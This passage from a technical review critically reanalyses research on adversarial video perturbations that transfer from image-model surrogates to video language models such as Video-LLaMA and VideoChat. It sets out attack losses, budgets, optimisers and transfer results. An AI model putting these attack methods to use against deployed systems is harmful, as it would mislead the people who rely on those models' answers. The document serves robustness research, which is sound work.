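| Mean | 35.80 | 57.98 | 55.97 | 26.80 | 52.0 |

InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 were slightly weaker surrogates, with averages of 53.63 and 53.88 percent. InstructBLIP did no better than MiniGPT-4, even though its Q-Former takes the user's instruction into account, which might have helped with questions. On MSRVTT-QA, the four ASRs with BLIP-2 were 47.93, 53.78, 62.38 and 78.95 percent, with the victims in the same order.

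Those four rates average 60.76 percent, as in the paper's table, but the average in the abstract is 58.26 percent. The lower figure seems to be left over from the 2025 version, where Huang and colleagues reported 55.48 percent for MSVD-QA and 58.26 percent for MSRVTT-QA. They updated only the MSVD-QA figure in the published abstract.

Both averages rose by exactly 2.50 points between the versions. On MSVD-QA, the rates for Chat-UniVi (43.39 to 48.39 percent) and LLaVA-NeXT-Video (40.54 to 45.54 percent) each rose by exactly 5.00 points, while the rates for the other two victim models did not change. A new run would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the change was probably a correction to the table.

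The corrected rates fit the accuracies better. They imply that, for each victim, between 2.7 and 3.9 of every 100 answers changed from wrong to right. The old ASR for Chat-UniVi would imply only about 0.3 in every 100.

The I2V baseline is also lower in the 2025 version, averaging 27.55 percent in the same comparison on MSVD-QA, about 8 points below the published figure. The published 22-point gap between I2V and I2V-MLLM is therefore the more conservative estimate.

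Huang and colleagues describe I2V-MLLM as competitive with white-box attacks. Their main comparison is with "Vanilla", a simplified version of FMM that can change every pixel of the frames its surrogate reads. When Vanilla attacks the model it was computed on, its ASR averages 60.46 percent across the four models. On Video-LLaMA it reaches 64.14 percent, less than the 74.91 percent that I2V-MLLM reaches without using Video-LLaMA's weights. But a white-box attacker could also submit the I2V-MLLM video, so a good white-box attack should do at least as well. The result may therefore reflect Vanilla's weakness as much as I2V-MLLM's strength.

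### Answers that change without an effective attack

As noted earlier, an attack that does no damage can still have an ASR well above zero. Suppose that a model answers question i correctly with probability p_i each time, because it samples its words at random or because tiny changes to the input tip close decisions. If one run serves as the clean result and another as the attacked one, the expected ASR is roughly

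$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

If a model always gets 45 of 100 questions right, always gets 25 wrong, and gets the other 30 right half the time, it scores about 60 in every run. About 15 of those 60 correct answers are lucky, and half of those 15 will be wrong on the next run, so an attack with no effect has an ASR of 7.5/60, or 12.5 percent.

FMM perturbations computed on VideoChat failed to lower the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video on MSVD-QA, which rose from 48.95 to 51.30 percent, yet their ASR was 15.38 percent. Out of every 100 questions, about 7.5 answers changed from right to wrong and 9.9 from wrong to right.

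Video-LLaMA is the least stable of the four victim models on MSVD-QA. FMM and Vanilla perturbations computed on VideoChat each turn 20.74 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones, yet its accuracy is slightly higher under both than on clean video. Since two quite different perturbations have the same attack success rate and neither lowers accuracy, the changes seem to come mostly from Video-LLaMA itself, or from the judge.

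The highest ASR on MSVD-QA that came without any loss of accuracy is a rough noise floor for each victim model. It is 8.70 percent for Chat-UniVi, 18.76 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 13.49 for VideoChat and 20.74 for Video-LLaMA, an average of about 15 percent. An ASR of 20 percent could therefore reflect real damage to Chat-UniVi but only noise for Video-LLaMA.

A random-noise control would measure this floor directly, but none of the tables in Huang and colleagues has one. It would have taken little extra work, because the attack starts from uniform random noise within the budget and could simply be stopped before the first step. Running the clean videos twice would also separate answers that change by themselves from answers that change because of noise in the pixels.

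Subtracting the floor from the ASR isn't quite right, because a real attack can also permanently overturn the unstable answers. The share of accuracy lost is a useful second measure, since changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. Zhang and colleagues get the same cancellation by measuring the drop in benchmark scores. However, this measure understates the damage because it includes the victim model's lucky correct answers on perturbed videos. A fair estimate probably lies between the ASR and the share of accuracy lost.

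On MSVD-QA, I2V-MLLM with BLIP-2 has an ASR of 57.98 percent and reduces accuracy by 52.0 percent. These two measures are close, so noise can't explain the main result. For I2V with CLIP they are far apart, at 35.80 and 14.4 percent. Much of I2V's apparent success on these models consists of answers changing in both directions, so ASR understates the advantage of I2V-MLLM. The judge's ratings of the answers, on a scale up to 5, show the same pattern. Averaged over the four victims, they fell from 3.2 on clean video to 2.8 under I2V and 1.8 under I2V-MLLM.

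The choice of measure also reverses the comparison between the datasets. By ASR, I2V-MLLM does slightly better on MSRVTT-QA than on MSVD-QA, but it removes 45.0 percent of the victims' accuracy on MSRVTT-QA, against 52.0 percent on MSVD-QA. I2V removes 6.3 percent on MSRVTT-QA, despite an ASR of 30.17. All four victims have much lower clean accuracy on MSRVTT-QA, between 29 and 40 percent, so they start with more wrong answers that can become right by chance.

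### The averages for the older attacks

Huang and colleagues compare I2V-MLLM with FMM and Vanilla perturbations computed on the video language models themselves. For each FMM or Vanilla surrogate, they average the ASR over all four victims, including the surrogate. They use these averages to measure transfer, but one of the four results in each average is white-box. I2V and I2V-MLLM have no white-box results because their surrogates are image models.

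Vanilla perturbations computed on Video-LLaMA average 29.04 percent, but this includes the white-box result of 64.14 percent on Video-LLaMA itself. The average over the other three victims is 17.34 percent. Removing the white-box result lowers the average further for Vanilla perturbations computed on VideoChat, from 26.23 to 12.01 percent. The drop is smaller for FMM perturbations computed on Video-LLaMA, from 17.31 to 13.77 percent.

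This flaw makes the older attacks look better than they are, so correcting it strengthens the case for I2V-MLLM. A fair comparison must also exclude Video-LLaMA from the I2V-MLLM average, because it is the victim with the highest ASR. On the other three victims, the average ASR is 52.34 percent for I2V-MLLM with BLIP-2, 35.56 percent for I2V with CLIP, and 17.34 percent for Vanilla.

Frame coverage explains little of the difference. Vanilla changes only the frames its surrogate reads, and a victim may read others. But when Huang and colleagues copied Vanilla's perturbations across the whole video, the average over the same three victims rose only to 21.56 percent.

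Many of the transfer results for Vanilla are no higher than the noise floor. Its perturbations computed on VideoChat have ASRs of 7.35 percent on Chat-UniVi, 7.93 percent on LLaVA-NeXT-Video and 20.74 percent on Video-LLaMA, and accuracy fell only on Chat-UniVi, by 1.3 points. The clearest case of real transfer is from Video-LLaMA to LLaVA-NeXT-Video, where accuracy fell from 48.95 to 41.01 percent. Huang and colleagues think perturbations computed on a video language model fit that model's video module too closely to work on other models.

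FMM is a poor test of that explanation because it barely works on its own surrogate in these experiments. Its white-box ASRs on MSVD-QA range from 14.62 to 27.93 percent, and on VideoChat and LLaVA-NeXT-Video they are within two percentage points of the noise floor. Huang and colleagues attribute this to FMM perturbing only some of the frames, while the model may read others. An attack that hasn't succeeded on its surrogate has little to transfer, so the evidence for poor transfer between video language models rests on Vanilla.

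### What each part of the attack contributes

I2V-MLLM differs from I2V in its surrogate, its averaging of features over time, its attack on the projector and its use of text. Huang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to combining vision and text, and their ablations (tests that remove or change one part of the attack) partly support this.

They first compared the encoder loss alone, the two projector losses alone, and all three together. The encoder loss and the pair of projector losses each gave what they call satisfactory performance, and combining all three worked best. They show the results only in a bar chart, without exact values. The vertical axis labels stop at 60 percent, well below the 74.91 percent that the full attack reaches on Video-LLaMA in the main results, so these bars probably come from a weaker run.

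The ablation on the loss weights also gave lower results than the main experiment. Huang and colleagues varied the ratio of the encoder loss to the projector losses from 1:5 to 5:1. At 1:1, the ratio used in the main experiment, the average ASR was 48.61 percent, compared with 57.98 percent in the main experiment, and the ASR on Video-LLaMA was 64.57 percent. In the ablation comparing captions with bare questions, the ASR for captions was similar, at 49.36 percent. These ablations seem to share some setting that makes the attack about nine points weaker, so their results are safest to compare only with one another.

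In the weight ablation, the average ranged only from 46.44 to 48.61 percent. Huang and colleagues chose a 1:1 ratio because it did best, but it beat the next-best ratio by less than one point. This low sensitivity makes sense if the losses mostly favor the same perturbations. The projector computes its output from the encoder's, so a perturbation that badly distorts one will usually distort the other.

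The type of projector seems to matter more. Huang and colleagues class the projectors of LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, two other image-input models, as linear, and omit the caption loss when using these models as surrogates. The average attack success rate on MSVD-QA was 47.92 percent with LLaVA and 48.49 percent with mPLUG-Owl. (The paper prints 46.74 for mPLUG-Owl, but the four rates it lists average 48.49.) The three surrogates with a Q-Former averaged between 53.63 and 57.98 percent.

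Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that interaction between image and text plays a critical role. However, the Q-Former's advantage varies by victim. Averaged over the surrogates of each type, it is about 3 points on both Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 8 on VideoChat and 14 on Video-LLaMA. VideoChat and Video-LLaMA also contain Q-Formers and the BLIP-2 vision encoder, so the larger gains there may come from similarity between surrogate and victim.

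In the LLaVA result, over half of the 22-point gap between I2V and I2V-MLLM appears without any captions or Q-Former. LLaVA uses a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, the same type as I2V's surrogate, and the attack on it involves no text, yet that attack averages 12 points more than I2V. The averages over time, the attack on the projector's output and differences in which encoder features the two attacks use could all contribute, and the ablations do not separate them.

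The optimiser makes a modest difference. In the 2025 version, Huang and colleagues tried momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, and Nesterov's method, which also computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point. Momentum raised the average ASR from 55.48 to 59.76 percent, and Nesterov's method to 60.67 percent. Against the corrected starting average of 57.98 percent, the gains are about 2 and 3 points.

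The same changes had mixed effects on perturbations computed on video language models. For Vanilla on Video-LLaMA, Nesterov's method cut the white-box ASR from 63.96 to 28.53 percent. Momentum instead raised it to 72.22 percent, and increased the ASR on LLaVA-NeXT-Video from 31.82 to 43.06 percent. Huang and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly helps when the surrogate is a video language model, but the increase on LLaVA-NeXT-Video suggests that momentum can help.

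### The perturbation budget

With BLIP-2 as the surrogate, the average ASR on MSVD-QA rises with every doubling of the budget:

| Budget (out of 255) | Average ASR, percent | Gain over the previous budget, points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.22 | |
| 4 | 25.64 | 7.42 |
| 8 | 40.66 | 15.02 |
| 16 | 57.98 | 17.32 |
| 32 | 69.79 | 11.81 |

The average is only about 3 points above the noise floor at a budget of 2 and about 10 points above it at 4. The attack clearly works at 8, so transfer doesn't require a budget of 16.

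The ASR rises less when the budget goes from 16 to 32 than it did at the previous increase. The victim models can answer some questions without usable video, which limits how high the ASR can go. The optimisation may also limit it. If Huang and colleagues used 50 steps of size 1 at every budget, PGD could move a pixel value by at most 50, too little to cross the 64-wide range from −32 to +32. At a budget of 2, a step of 1 is coarse because it is half the budget. Matching the step size to each budget might give somewhat higher rates at budgets of 2 and 32.

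### Broader questions about the video

The main experiments use questions with very short reference answers. Huang and colleagues also tested broader video understanding on a subset of ActivityNet-200, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the responses from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including correctness, detail and understanding of time. The correctness scores were as follows:

| Victim model | Clean video | White-box Vanilla | I2V-MLLM with BLIP-2 |
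|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 2.02 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 2.38 | 2.07 | 2.10 |
| VideoChat | 1.87 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Video-LLaMA | 1.88 | 1.27 | 1.26 |

The lowest possible score is 1, so VideoChat lost 0.81 of the 0.87 points it could lose. LLaVA-NeXT-Video lost only 0.28 of a possible 1.38, although the attack made 45.54 percent of its correct short answers on MSVD-QA wrong. The white-box attack did hardly any more damage to this model.

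Temporal understanding scores also fell, from 1.75 to 1.18 for Chat-UniVi and from 1.97 to 1.55 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video. None of the losses depends on the order of the frames, so the models probably misinterpreted what the frames showed and therefore couldn't tell the order of events.

A low score doesn't show whether the model fluently described something else or produced garbled output. In the examples Huang and colleagues use to illustrate the attack, the wrong answers are fluent. For instance, a man catching a ball becomes a man catching a yellow frisbee. A few chosen examples can't show how common each kind of failure is, and neither can the ASR, because it counts both as wrong answers.

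## How far transfer depends on a shared encoder

Huang and colleagues call I2V-MLLM a black-box attack, but when BLIP-2 is the surrogate, the attacker already has Video-LLaMA's vision encoder. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "gray-box" for a similar setting, in which the attacker has the victim's vision encoder but not its projector or language model.

### Same encoder, fine-tuned copy or unrelated encoder

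The victim's encoder may be an unchanged copy of the surrogate's, a fine-tuned copy, or an unrelated network. This matters because, according to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a perturbation transfers only if it changes the output of the victim's encoder and that change passes through the projector and the language model to alter the answer.

If the victim uses an unchanged copy of the surrogate's encoder, the attacker needs almost no extra work to make the perturbation affect the victim's encoder too, as long as the victim resizes and crops its frames in the same way as the surrogate. If the copy has been fine-tuned, the effect depends on how much the training changed the encoder. If the victim uses an unrelated encoder, the attacker needs two separately trained networks to react to the same pixel changes.

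Video-LLaMA uses an unchanged copy of the BLIP-2 encoder used in the attack, VideoChat uses something close to a fine-tuned copy, and Chat-UniVi uses an unrelated encoder. LLaVA-NeXT-Video can't be classified because Huang and colleagues don't name its encoder.

When Huang and colleagues run the older I2V attack with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, the surrogate shares its encoder with Chat-UniVi instead of with VideoChat and Video-LLaMA. The video classifiers that I2V fooled in 2021 were also unrelated to its surrogates, so transfer to a classifier does not require shared weights.

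### BLIP-2 and LLaVA as surrogates

Huang and colleagues' comparison of surrogates offers a rough test of how much a shared encoder adds. These are the attack success rates on MSVD-QA, in percent:

| Victim model | Victim's encoder | LLaVA as surrogate | BLIP-2 as surrogate | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 41.31 | 48.39 | 7.08 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Not named | 43.32 | 45.54 | 2.22 |
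| VideoChat | BLIP-2's, lightly adapted | 50.31 | 63.09 | 12.78 |
| Video-LLaMA | BLIP-2's, frozen | 56.72 | 74.91 | 18.19 |

Replacing LLaVA with BLIP-2 as the source model adds an average of 15.5 points on the two victim models that use BLIP-2's encoder and 4.7 points on the other two, a difference of about 11 points. When InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 replaces LLaVA instead, the difference is only about 6 points, although both models start from BLIP-2.

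But VideoChat and Video-LLaMA may be easier to fool. With LLaVA as the surrogate, their average ASR is 53.5 percent, against 42.3 percent for the other two victims, even though LLaVA uses a different encoder from theirs. The gap is about as large with mPLUG-Owl. A fixed difference in vulnerability would cancel out in the subtraction, but any improvement in the attack might also have a larger effect on a more vulnerable model. BLIP-2 seems to be a better surrogate in general, since it beats LLaVA even on Chat-UniVi, which uses LLaVA's type of encoder.

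Even if the 11 points come from similarity, the encoder may not account for all of them. Replacing LLaVA with BLIP-2 also adds a Q-Former and the caption loss to the attack, and Video-LLaMA contains BLIP-2's Q-Former as well as its encoder.

I2V partially tests the effect of a shared encoder, because its surrogate is only an encoder. If sharing an encoder were decisive, I2V should reduce Chat-UniVi's accuracy the most. It does on MSRVTT-QA, where Chat-UniVi loses 12.8 percent of its accuracy, LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7.6 percent, Video-LLaMA 4.0 percent and VideoChat 0.8 percent. On MSVD-QA, however, VideoChat loses the most, at 17.7 percent, and Chat-UniVi loses 15.4 percent.

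A shared encoder isn't enough for perturbations to transfer. With the older Vanilla attack, perturbations computed on VideoChat did not lower Video-LLaMA's accuracy, although the two models use nearly the same image encoder. Those computed on Video-LLaMA lowered VideoChat's accuracy on MSVD-QA by less than one point. Vanilla may exploit details of the layers after the encoder, which the two models don't share. I2V-MLLM targets the encoder's output directly, so it is more likely to benefit from a shared encoder.

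A crossed experiment could test whether transfer depends on a shared encoder or on some video language models being easier to attack. It would craft one set of perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14 and another on EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, using the same encoder loss without captions or a projector, and test both sets on several video language models built on each encoder. If sharing matters, each set should work best against models that use the encoder it was crafted on. If some models are easier to attack, the same models should do worst against both sets. A stricter version, which would take more compute, would train one video language model twice with the same data and language model, changing only the encoder.

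### The correlation between features

Huang and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism inside the models. As the attack ran, they recorded the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features in BLIP-2's encoder and projector, and in each victim's video encoder and language model. They then computed the Pearson correlation between BLIP-2's curve and the victim's. All the coefficients were above 0.90, and those for VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, the two victims with the highest attack success rates, were exactly 1. Huang and colleagues conclude that a higher correlation goes with better transfer.

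This is weak evidence because the correlation ignores how far the features move. The similar analysis of I2V on video classifiers has the same weakness. Suppose BLIP-2's similarity falls from 1.0 to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 over four measurements, while a victim's falls from 1.00 to 0.97, 0.95 and 0.94. The correlation is exactly 1, although the victim's features have hardly changed. Any two curves that fall quickly at first and then level off will correlate strongly, and PGD tends to produce curves of that shape.

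A coefficient of 1 is also unsurprising when the victim contains the surrogate's encoder, as Video-LLaMA does, because part of the analysis then compares a network with a copy of itself. With only four victims, there is a one-in-six chance that the two with the highest correlations would also have the two highest attack success rates, even if the two measures were unrelated.

A more informative test would compare videos instead of iterations. If the mechanism is shared, the same videos should have the largest feature shifts in both BLIP-2 and the victim model, and those should be the videos the victim gets wrong. Running the same analysis on attacks that fail to transfer would show whether a high correlation distinguishes success from failure.

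### VEAttack

Mei and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on image-input models. Their attack, VEAttack, uses only the vision encoder and, like I2V, minimises the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features. These features are the patch tokens, which reach the language model through the projector. CLIP also returns a class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image. Some earlier attacks targeted that token, but many multimodal models never pass it to the language model. Mei and colleagues measured the effect on LLaVA-1.5's captions with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches captions written by people. At a budget of 4, attacking the class token lowered the score from 115.5 to 25.5, while attacking the patch tokens lowered it to 7.1.

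Mei and colleagues also show why a change in the encoder's output should reach the language model when the projector is linear. If the projector multiplies the visual features by a matrix W, and the attack changes those features by Δz, then

$$\lVert \Delta z\,W\rVert_F \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert_F,$$

where σ_min is the smallest factor by which W can stretch a vector and the norm is the square root of the summed squares. They measured σ_min at about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5. A change of length 10 in the encoder's output therefore reaches the language model with a length of at least 5.97. This is possible because W maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096, so it doesn't have to discard anything. No such guarantee applies to BLIP-2's Q-Former, which compresses its input.

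The bound applies to the size of the change but not to its effect on the answer. At the same budget of 4, VEAttack lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about images, only from 74.5 to 38.4 percent. Mei and colleagues found that the model pays less attention to the image when it answers questions than when it writes captions.

The transfer test used perturbations computed on CLIP ViT-L/14 and on two fine-tuned copies of it, TeCoA and FARE. Both copies were fine-tuned with adversarial training, which teaches an encoder to resist perturbations by showing it perturbed images. The targets were three versions of LLaVA-1.5, one with each of these encoders, and three models with other encoders. The table gives CIDEr scores, so lower means more damage. The perturbation budget was 8 for the three LLaVA columns and 16 for the others.

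| Perturbations computed on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Perturbations made on CLIP destroy the captions when the victim uses CLIP unchanged, but do almost nothing when it uses either adversarially fine-tuned copy. One score rose under attack, probably because the clean scores come from the full dataset and the attacked scores from 500 images. So starting from the same weights doesn't guarantee transfer. Adversarial training is an extreme case, though, because it is designed to make such perturbations fail. Ordinary video language models aren't fine-tuned for that purpose.

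Transfer works much better in the opposite direction. Perturbations made on FARE lower the score of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP from 115.5 to 38.7, and they transfer better than perturbations made on CLIP to all three models with other encoders. Mei and colleagues compared how far the features moved, which the correlation analysis above leaves out. Attacking FARE moved CLIP's features a long way, while attacking CLIP barely moved FARE's. They suggest that a robust encoder forces the attacker to find larger changes that also affect other networks. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder might therefore do better with a robust surrogate than with the ordinary encoders Huang and colleagues used.

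MiniGPT-4 is the most relevant victim for video because it uses BLIP-2's vision encoder, as Video-LLaMA does. Perturbations made on ordinary CLIP lower its CIDEr score by 43 percent, but lower the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by only 5 to 6 percent. Perturbations therefore seem to transfer unusually well between CLIP ViT-L/14 and BLIP-2's ViT-G/14, the two encoders that recur in the video victims. This could explain why perturbations made on LLaVA work on Video-LLaMA even though the two models have different encoders. For the same reason, results on these older video models may overstate transfer to models with other encoders.

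A common training method isn't enough for transfer either. Mei and colleagues list Qwen-VL's encoder as a larger CLIP model, yet perturbations computed on CLIP barely affect Qwen-VL. They also tried the reverse, computing perturbations on the encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 at a budget of 16. These sharply lowered the two models' CIDEr scores, to 19.3 for Qwen-VL and 9.1 for mPLUG-Owl2, but left LLaVA-1.5 at 119.4 and 114.5, about its clean level.

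Mei and colleagues think that large models adapt their encoders so much that the features no longer match those of other models. As evidence, they plot features from three encoders in two dimensions, and each encoder's features form a separate cluster. But rotating all of one encoder's features would also produce a separate cluster without changing the information in them, so the plot is weaker evidence than the failed attacks.

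### The Transferable Video Attack

Open video encoders match some video models more closely than image encoders do. In *From Pretrain to Pain* (AAAI 2026), Lu, Yu and colleagues study an attacker who has an open video encoder but knows nothing about the task, training data or other parts of the model built on it. They call their method the Transferable Video Attack (TVA).

Their first theorem describes how the ideal perturbation for the victim drifts away from the one computed on the open encoder. They write the encoder as a chain of m blocks f_1 to f_m, and represent fine-tuning as a change h_i to each block. By the chain rule, the gradient at the pixels is a product of the blocks' derivatives, so the victim's update differs from the attacker's by

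$$\nabla L\cdot\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\big(\nabla f_i+\nabla h_i\big)-\prod_{i=1}^{m}\nabla f_i\right).$$

Small changes can compound across blocks. If fine-tuning raised the derivative of each of 12 blocks from 1 to 1.05, the product would rise from 1 to about 1.80. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign would take the same step either way. In a real network the derivatives are matrices, so the gradient can change direction as well as size, and some of the signs flip.

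If the victim instead keeps the encoder f frozen and puts a new head on top of it, the difference becomes

$$\nabla L\cdot\nabla h_g(z)\cdot\nabla f(x),$$

where z is the encoder's output and h_g is the difference between the new head and the original one. The encoder's own derivative ∇f is the same for attacker and victim. The new head can change which features matter, but not how the pixels affect those features.

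The theorem shows why the two gradients differ but does not bound the difference. It also uses the same loss gradient for both models, although the attacker's feature loss differs from the victim's task loss. The amount of transfer therefore has to be measured experimentally.

TVA begins with a simple loss, the sum of absolute differences between clean and perturbed features, and adds two others. One is contrastive. With z_i for the clean features of frame i and z′_i for the perturbed ones, half of this loss is the average over all frames of

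$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z'_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(z_i\cdot z'_j/\tau)}.$$

The fraction measures how well a clean frame matches its own perturbed version compared with the perturbed versions of other frames. The constant τ sets how sharply it favours the best match. If the fraction falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30. The attack therefore raises the loss, so that frames no longer match their own perturbed versions. (Lu and colleagues sometimes describe the loss as making clean and perturbed features more similar, which is what minimising it would do.)

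The other half swaps the roles, comparing each perturbed frame with all the clean ones. Lu and colleagues argue that either half alone gives unbalanced gradients. Their formula for the first half leaves out how a perturbed frame affects the other frames' denominators, so it probably exaggerates the imbalance.

The second added loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the features of neighbouring perturbed frames, averaged over the video. It resembles the neighbouring-frame terms in the 2023 attacks on video classifiers, and again it contributes little.

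Lu and colleagues measured these contributions on temporal action detection, where a model finds when each action in a long video starts and ends. With a plain sign-gradient attack on the simple loss, the victim models' average precision on the Thumos14 dataset was 10.98 percent. Adding the loss for neighbouring frames alone lowered it to 9.90, adding the contrastive loss alone lowered it to 4.00, and adding both lowered it to 3.32.

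The same experiments compare a frozen encoder with a fine-tuned one. The surrogate was VideoMAE, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. Three of the victims, ActionFormer, TriDet and DyFADet, used features from a frozen encoder, while AdaTAD used a fine-tuned VideoMAE. The attacks had a budget of 8 and only four steps. On Thumos14, the plain attack cut the average precision of the three models with frozen encoders by 85 percent and that of AdaTAD by 60 percent. TVA combined with momentum cut it by 99 percent for the three models and 92 percent for AdaTAD.

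Fine-tuning therefore gave some protection against a simple attack and much less against TVA. AdaTAD's fine-tuning trains relatively few parameters, so heavier fine-tuning might protect a model better. AdaTAD's design also differs from that of the other three victim models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

Older techniques for making perturbations work on unknown models had mixed results on Thumos14. The plain attack lowered the victims' average precision to 10.98 percent. Momentum lowered it to 9.93 percent, and FTM, which mixes perturbations into clean features during the attack, lowered it to 6.43 percent. But BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of each frame, left it at 48.98 percent, close to the clean level. When the attacker has most of the victim's encoder, changing the frames this heavily may only weaken the attack, especially with so few steps.

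Lu and colleagues then attacked multimodal models, with a perturbation budget of 8 and 20 steps. They computed perturbations on LanguageBind, the video encoder in Video-LLaVA, and tested Video-LLaVA on the 20 tasks of MVBench, a video question-answering benchmark. TVA had an average ASR of 42.10 percent, against 29.52 percent for the plain attack. The results ranged by task from 20.00 percent for questions about changes of state to 79.01 percent for questions about fine-grained actions.

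They also tested three pairs of surrogate and victim on three tasks from another benchmark, SEEDBench. These are the average ASRs, in percent:

| Surrogate | Victim | Plain attack | With momentum | TVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind | Video-LLaVA | 33.31 | 3.84 | 53.87 |
| Q-Former | VideoChat2 | 45.28 | 47.02 | 48.42 |
| SigLIP | LLaVA-NeXT | 36.86 | 59.05 | 61.39 |

The last two surrogates come from image models, and with them TVA barely beats ordinary momentum. For LLaVA-NeXT, the percentages imply that TVA changed 54 of 71 correct answers on action recognition and 48 of 70 on action prediction, while momentum changed 48 and 49. The two attacks tied on the third task. These small differences are little evidence that TVA's extra losses help when the surrogate is an image encoder. The large gain on Video-LLaVA is also hard to interpret, because momentum alone reached only 3.84 percent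 there, compared with 25.79 percent on MVBench, which suggests a problem with that run.

None of these tests includes a matched pair with unrelated encoders. The nearest comparison is on LLaVA-NeXT, where X-Transfer and AnyAttack, two attacks designed to work across many models, had average ASRs of 32.18 and 33.66 percent. Both are just over half of TVA's 61.39 percent, but the attacks differ in much more than their surrogates.

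### Attacks on unrelated encoders

Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested victim models with unrelated encoders, again using still images. They computed perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14 and asked each victim model to describe 1,000 photographs. A multimodal model judged whether the attack had succeeded. Of the three victim models, only LLaVA uses the same type of encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14; the others were Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

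| Attack | ASR on LLaVA, percent | ASR on Qwen2.5-VL, percent | ASR on InternVL3, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues' attack | 41.8 | 24.2 | 24.6 |
| VT-Attack | 46.0 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
| Grounding-Driven Attack | 55.4 | 39.0 | 41.2 |

For these three attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) is 14 to 18 points lower on the models with other encoders. This is the clearest estimate of how much the ASR falls without a shared encoder, although the victim models also differ in age, size and language model. For some weaker attacks in the same comparison, the gap almost disappears.

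The rates on LLaVA are surprisingly low for a shared encoder. Mei and colleagues found that VT-Attack lowered LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr score from 115.5 to 12.2 at half this budget, which would mean almost every caption was wrong. They ran the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 100 and measured success differently. How each experiment resized its images could also matter.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues attribute part of the poor transfer to where attacks concentrate their perturbations. They compared the fifth of image patches that CLIP ranks highest with the fifth that LLaVA relies on most, and measured overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.112, about the 0.111 expected of two random fifths, which would share 4 percent of the patches and together cover 36 percent. So even with the same type of encoder, CLIP's own attention predicted the patches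 the language model used no better than chance. Choosing the patches that best match a caption of the image raised the overlap to 0.223.

The attack therefore concentrates the perturbation on the patches that match a caption and adds losses that push those patches away from the caption's nouns. It scored 9.4 points higher than VT-Attack on LLaVA, 7.6 higher on Qwen2.5-VL and 9.6 higher on InternVL3. The gains are about the same whether or not the encoder is shared, so the method may mainly help the perturbation get past the language model rather than transfer from one encoder to another.

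The comparison may also favour the new attack, because its formula treats the budget of 8 as an average over the image, so some pixels can change by more. If the relevant patches covered a quarter of the image evenly, each pixel in them could change by about 27. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also describe 8 as the maximum change, which fits the formula only if they cap the result at 8.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, tried to separate the part of a perturbation that depends on the image from the part that depends on the surrogate. They computed perturbations on CLIP from three inputs: a real photograph, random noise, and the average of all the images in the dataset. When added to the real photograph, all three perturbations worked on CLIP. On ALBEF and TCL, two models with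 a different design, the perturbations from noise and from the average image lost more of their effect than the one from the photograph. Those two perturbations kept more of their effect on a version of CLIP that has a convolutional encoder.

An attack can thus exploit tendencies of a model family that have little to do with the image. To counter this, Yu and colleagues compute a second gradient from a nearly meaningless image at each step and subtract from the main gradient the component that points in the same direction.

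They also measured the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and victim's gradients with respect to the pixels. On ALBEF and TCL, it was higher for perturbations computed from the photograph than for those computed from noise or the average image. The same measurement between BLIP-2 and each video language model would test for a shared mechanism more directly than correlated curves do, because it would show whether a step that helps the attack on one model also helps on the other.

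## How averaging over time and token compression weaken a perturbation

To save computation, many video language models average, merge or drop some of the encoder's features before passing them to the language model. A perturbation that greatly changes the victim encoder's features for one frame may therefore change the language model's input only slightly.

### Averaging over frames

Take one patch position in K frames, and suppose the perturbation shifts the encoder's feature vector there by s_i in frame i. In a clean frame, s_i is zero. Temporal pooling averages the K vectors, so the average moves by

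$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i.$$

If m of K frames shift by the same vector d and the others are clean, the average shifts by (m/K)d. With eight frames, perturbing one shifts the average by d/8, perturbing four shifts it by d/2, and only perturbing all eight shifts it by the full d.

The directions of the shifts matter too. Suppose all K shifts have the same length L, and let c be the average cosine between two of them. Then

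$$\lVert\bar{s}\rVert = L\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\,c}{K}}.$$

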